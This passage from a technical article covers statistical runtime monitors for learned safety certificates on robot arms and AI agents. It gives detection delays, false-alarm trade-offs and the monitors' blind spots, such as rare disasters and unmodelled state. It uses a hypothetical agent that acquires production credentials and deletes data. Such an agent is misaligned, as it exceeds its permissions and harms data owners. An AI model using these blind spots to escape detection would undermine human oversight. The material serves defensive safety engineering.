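| All equal | 62.2% | 29.7% | 10.7% |
| Recent scores favoured | 77.0% | 28.2% | 10.8% |
| Similar states favoured | 79.6% | 83.8% | 43.1% |

The next table gives the number of alarms in 50 runs and, where at least half the runs had an alarm, the median delay in steps. For the control systems, the expected changes can be computed exactly. The last column does not show detection rates, because nobody knows exactly how many of those runs contained a violation.

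| Change | Steps in violation | All equal | Recent favoured | Similar states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% less heating | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, bursts in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, bursts in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Mass, 5% weaker steering | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Mass, 20% weaker steering | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

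In the building, the drift condition fails at some temperatures but holds on average over the run, so a monitor that weights all scores equally bets little. Giving more weight to scores from similar states reveals the violation, but no weighting is best in every case. When a synthetic violation was only temporary, giving more weight to recent scores worked better.

These delays are long for an agent. At 50 tool calls per run, 732 steps is about 15 runs, and 28,507 steps is about 570 runs.

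### Stopping a robot arm after an alarm

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar monitor on a robot arm that locked its joints after an alarm. A learned policy controlled the arm in three household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers introduced faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace.

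The stop reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19 of 180. Task completion fell only from 6.7% to 5.6%, but the faults had already prevented most runs from succeeding. The reduction in unsafe runs depended on a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold, 22% of runs were unsafe, compared with 11% with the rising threshold. No run without a fault caused an alarm at the lower threshold.

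An alarm doesn't mean that harm is near. After the dynamics changed in another of their systems, the barrier was no longer valid and 47% of the runs caused an alarm, but none became unsafe. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the more general point that benign shifts should not trigger costly interventions.

### A monitor for an agent

The made-up agent with production credentials shows what such a monitor could achieve. Suppose an update makes the agent obtain credentials in 5% of the steps it starts without them, instead of 1%. The barrier then rises by an average of 0.05 per step when the agent has no credentials, five times the allowance. The risk of a deletion over 50 steps rises from 0.47% to about 2.2%, which is above the certified 1.5%.

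In this example B is never below 1, so ℓ can be 0.01 when the agent has no credentials. The best stake is then about 4%, which multiplies the wealth by 5 when the agent obtains credentials and by 0.96 when it doesn't. With δ = 0.01, the alarm typically comes after about 112 such steps, or roughly three runs. With the cruder limit ℓ = B + c, the alarm takes about 186 steps. A similar test that counted only deletions would typically need more than 3,000 runs, including dozens of deletions, to show that the risk exceeds 1.5%.

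To use the monitor, the developer needs software that determines the abstract state after every tool call. If a language model has to judge whether a user has agreed to something, its mistakes will affect the scores. The monitor also can't detect a change in anything the state omits, unless it affects how the barrier's value changes.

Most agent runs are too short to give enough evidence on their own. In the example, 50 steps without credentials typically multiply the wealth by about 8, far less than the 100 needed. Cao and colleagues reset their monitor at the start of each run, so their limit on false alarms applies to each run separately. For an agent with 10,000 runs a day and δ = 0.01, this would allow up to 100 false alarms a day on average. They also suggest dividing δ among the runs, but an equal split among 10,000 would raise the threshold for each run to a million.

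It is better to carry the wealth over from one run to the next. This works because evidence of this kind from different times can be multiplied and remain valid, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains. If runs overlap, the monitor can process their steps in time order, but the drift condition must then hold given everything observed in all of them. If steps within a run depend on each other in unknown ways, the developer can use one score per run instead. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which audits how vision-language models read price charts, bets on independent episodes for this reason.

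A monitor can also pool evidence across similar states. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) simulates an agent on a row of 13 cells, where an unmodelled wind pushes it to the right. A monitor that learns about each transition separately takes about 2,100 steps to raise an alarm, while one that uses the cells' coordinates to share what it learns across them takes about 350. A monitor can miss a large change if it tracks the wrong quantity. One that uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome can't detect the wind if the agent moves left and right equally often, because the wind's effects on this measure cancel out.

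Their method also suits an interface certificate. It tests whether the environment's responses stay within a permitted set of probabilities, such as Baheri and Wei's confidence sets, and requires no Markov assumption. If a tool call leads to an outcome that the certifier had declared impossible, the method raises an alarm immediately. This gives developers a direct check on the certifier's lists of possible outcomes, because they can't prove those lists complete from logs collected before deployment.

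The developer must decide in advance what happens after an alarm. If halting the agent would be unsafe or too disruptive, it may be enough to stop it from obtaining new credentials while someone investigates.

### Harm without earlier evidence

The monitor limits false alarms, but it is not guaranteed to detect a violation in time. Some faults moved the robot arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. Giacobbe and colleagues' detection bound also applies only to violations that persist, and it requires many more steps for smaller violations, with the number quadrupling when the expected score is halved.

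A rare disaster can be even harder to anticipate. Suppose the made-up agent obtains credentials as rarely as before, but its chance of deleting data at each step with credentials rises from 0.5% to 5%. The risk over 50 steps rises to about 4%, yet the logs look almost the same until the first deletion, which the developer would notice without a monitor. Even a full stake on the step with that deletion would raise the wealth from 1 to only about 98, just short of the alarm threshold.

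A long period without an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate is valid, especially if the agent rarely enters dangerous states. Blocking an irreversible call before it runs offers protection that a monitor can't.

### When to withdraw or recompute a certificate

Neither monitoring paper gives a complete rule for renewing a certificate, but one follows from what each kind of certificate assumes.

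| Event | Certificate for one agent's policy | Certificate for the interface |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or settings | Withdraw it before release and collect new runs | Keep it if the environment responds to the new model's calls as before |
| New tool or permission | Withdraw it before the agent learns of the tool | Block the tool until the certifier has listed its outcomes and recomputed the risk |
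| New kind of task | Keep these tasks separate until they have their own test runs | Keep it if it covers the tasks' starting states |
| Alarm | Withdraw it and restrict the agent | Withdraw it and block the affected calls |

A new tool can change an agent's behaviour even if a shield blocks every attempt to use it, because the tool's description becomes part of the prompt. Hiding the tool from the model avoids this. A developer who can't keep new tasks separate can limit them to a fixed share of runs and add that share to the risk bound.

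An alarm may be due to chance, to a change since certification, or to a certificate that was wrong from the start. The monitor can't distinguish these causes, so the developer should immediately stop relying on the risk bound and then examine which states and calls contributed most to the wealth. If the cause is a fact missing from the abstract state, for example, new runs with the same state definition won't solve the problem.

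The runs that led to the alarm can help design a new barrier, but certifying it requires runs collected after the change and a stricter confidence level, as with any repeated attempt. Cao and colleagues retrained barriers and policies on collected runs, and in two systems, runs from the same starting states no longer raised alarms. They note that a low alarm rate alone doesn't establish that a certificate is valid.

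Restarting the monitor also creates another chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025), which applies a similar test to text generation, handles this by dividing δ among the periods, giving 6δ/(π²j²) to the jth. With δ = 0.01, the alarm threshold is about 164 in the first period, 658 in the second and 1,480 in the third, so the monitor becomes slower to detect changes with each restart.
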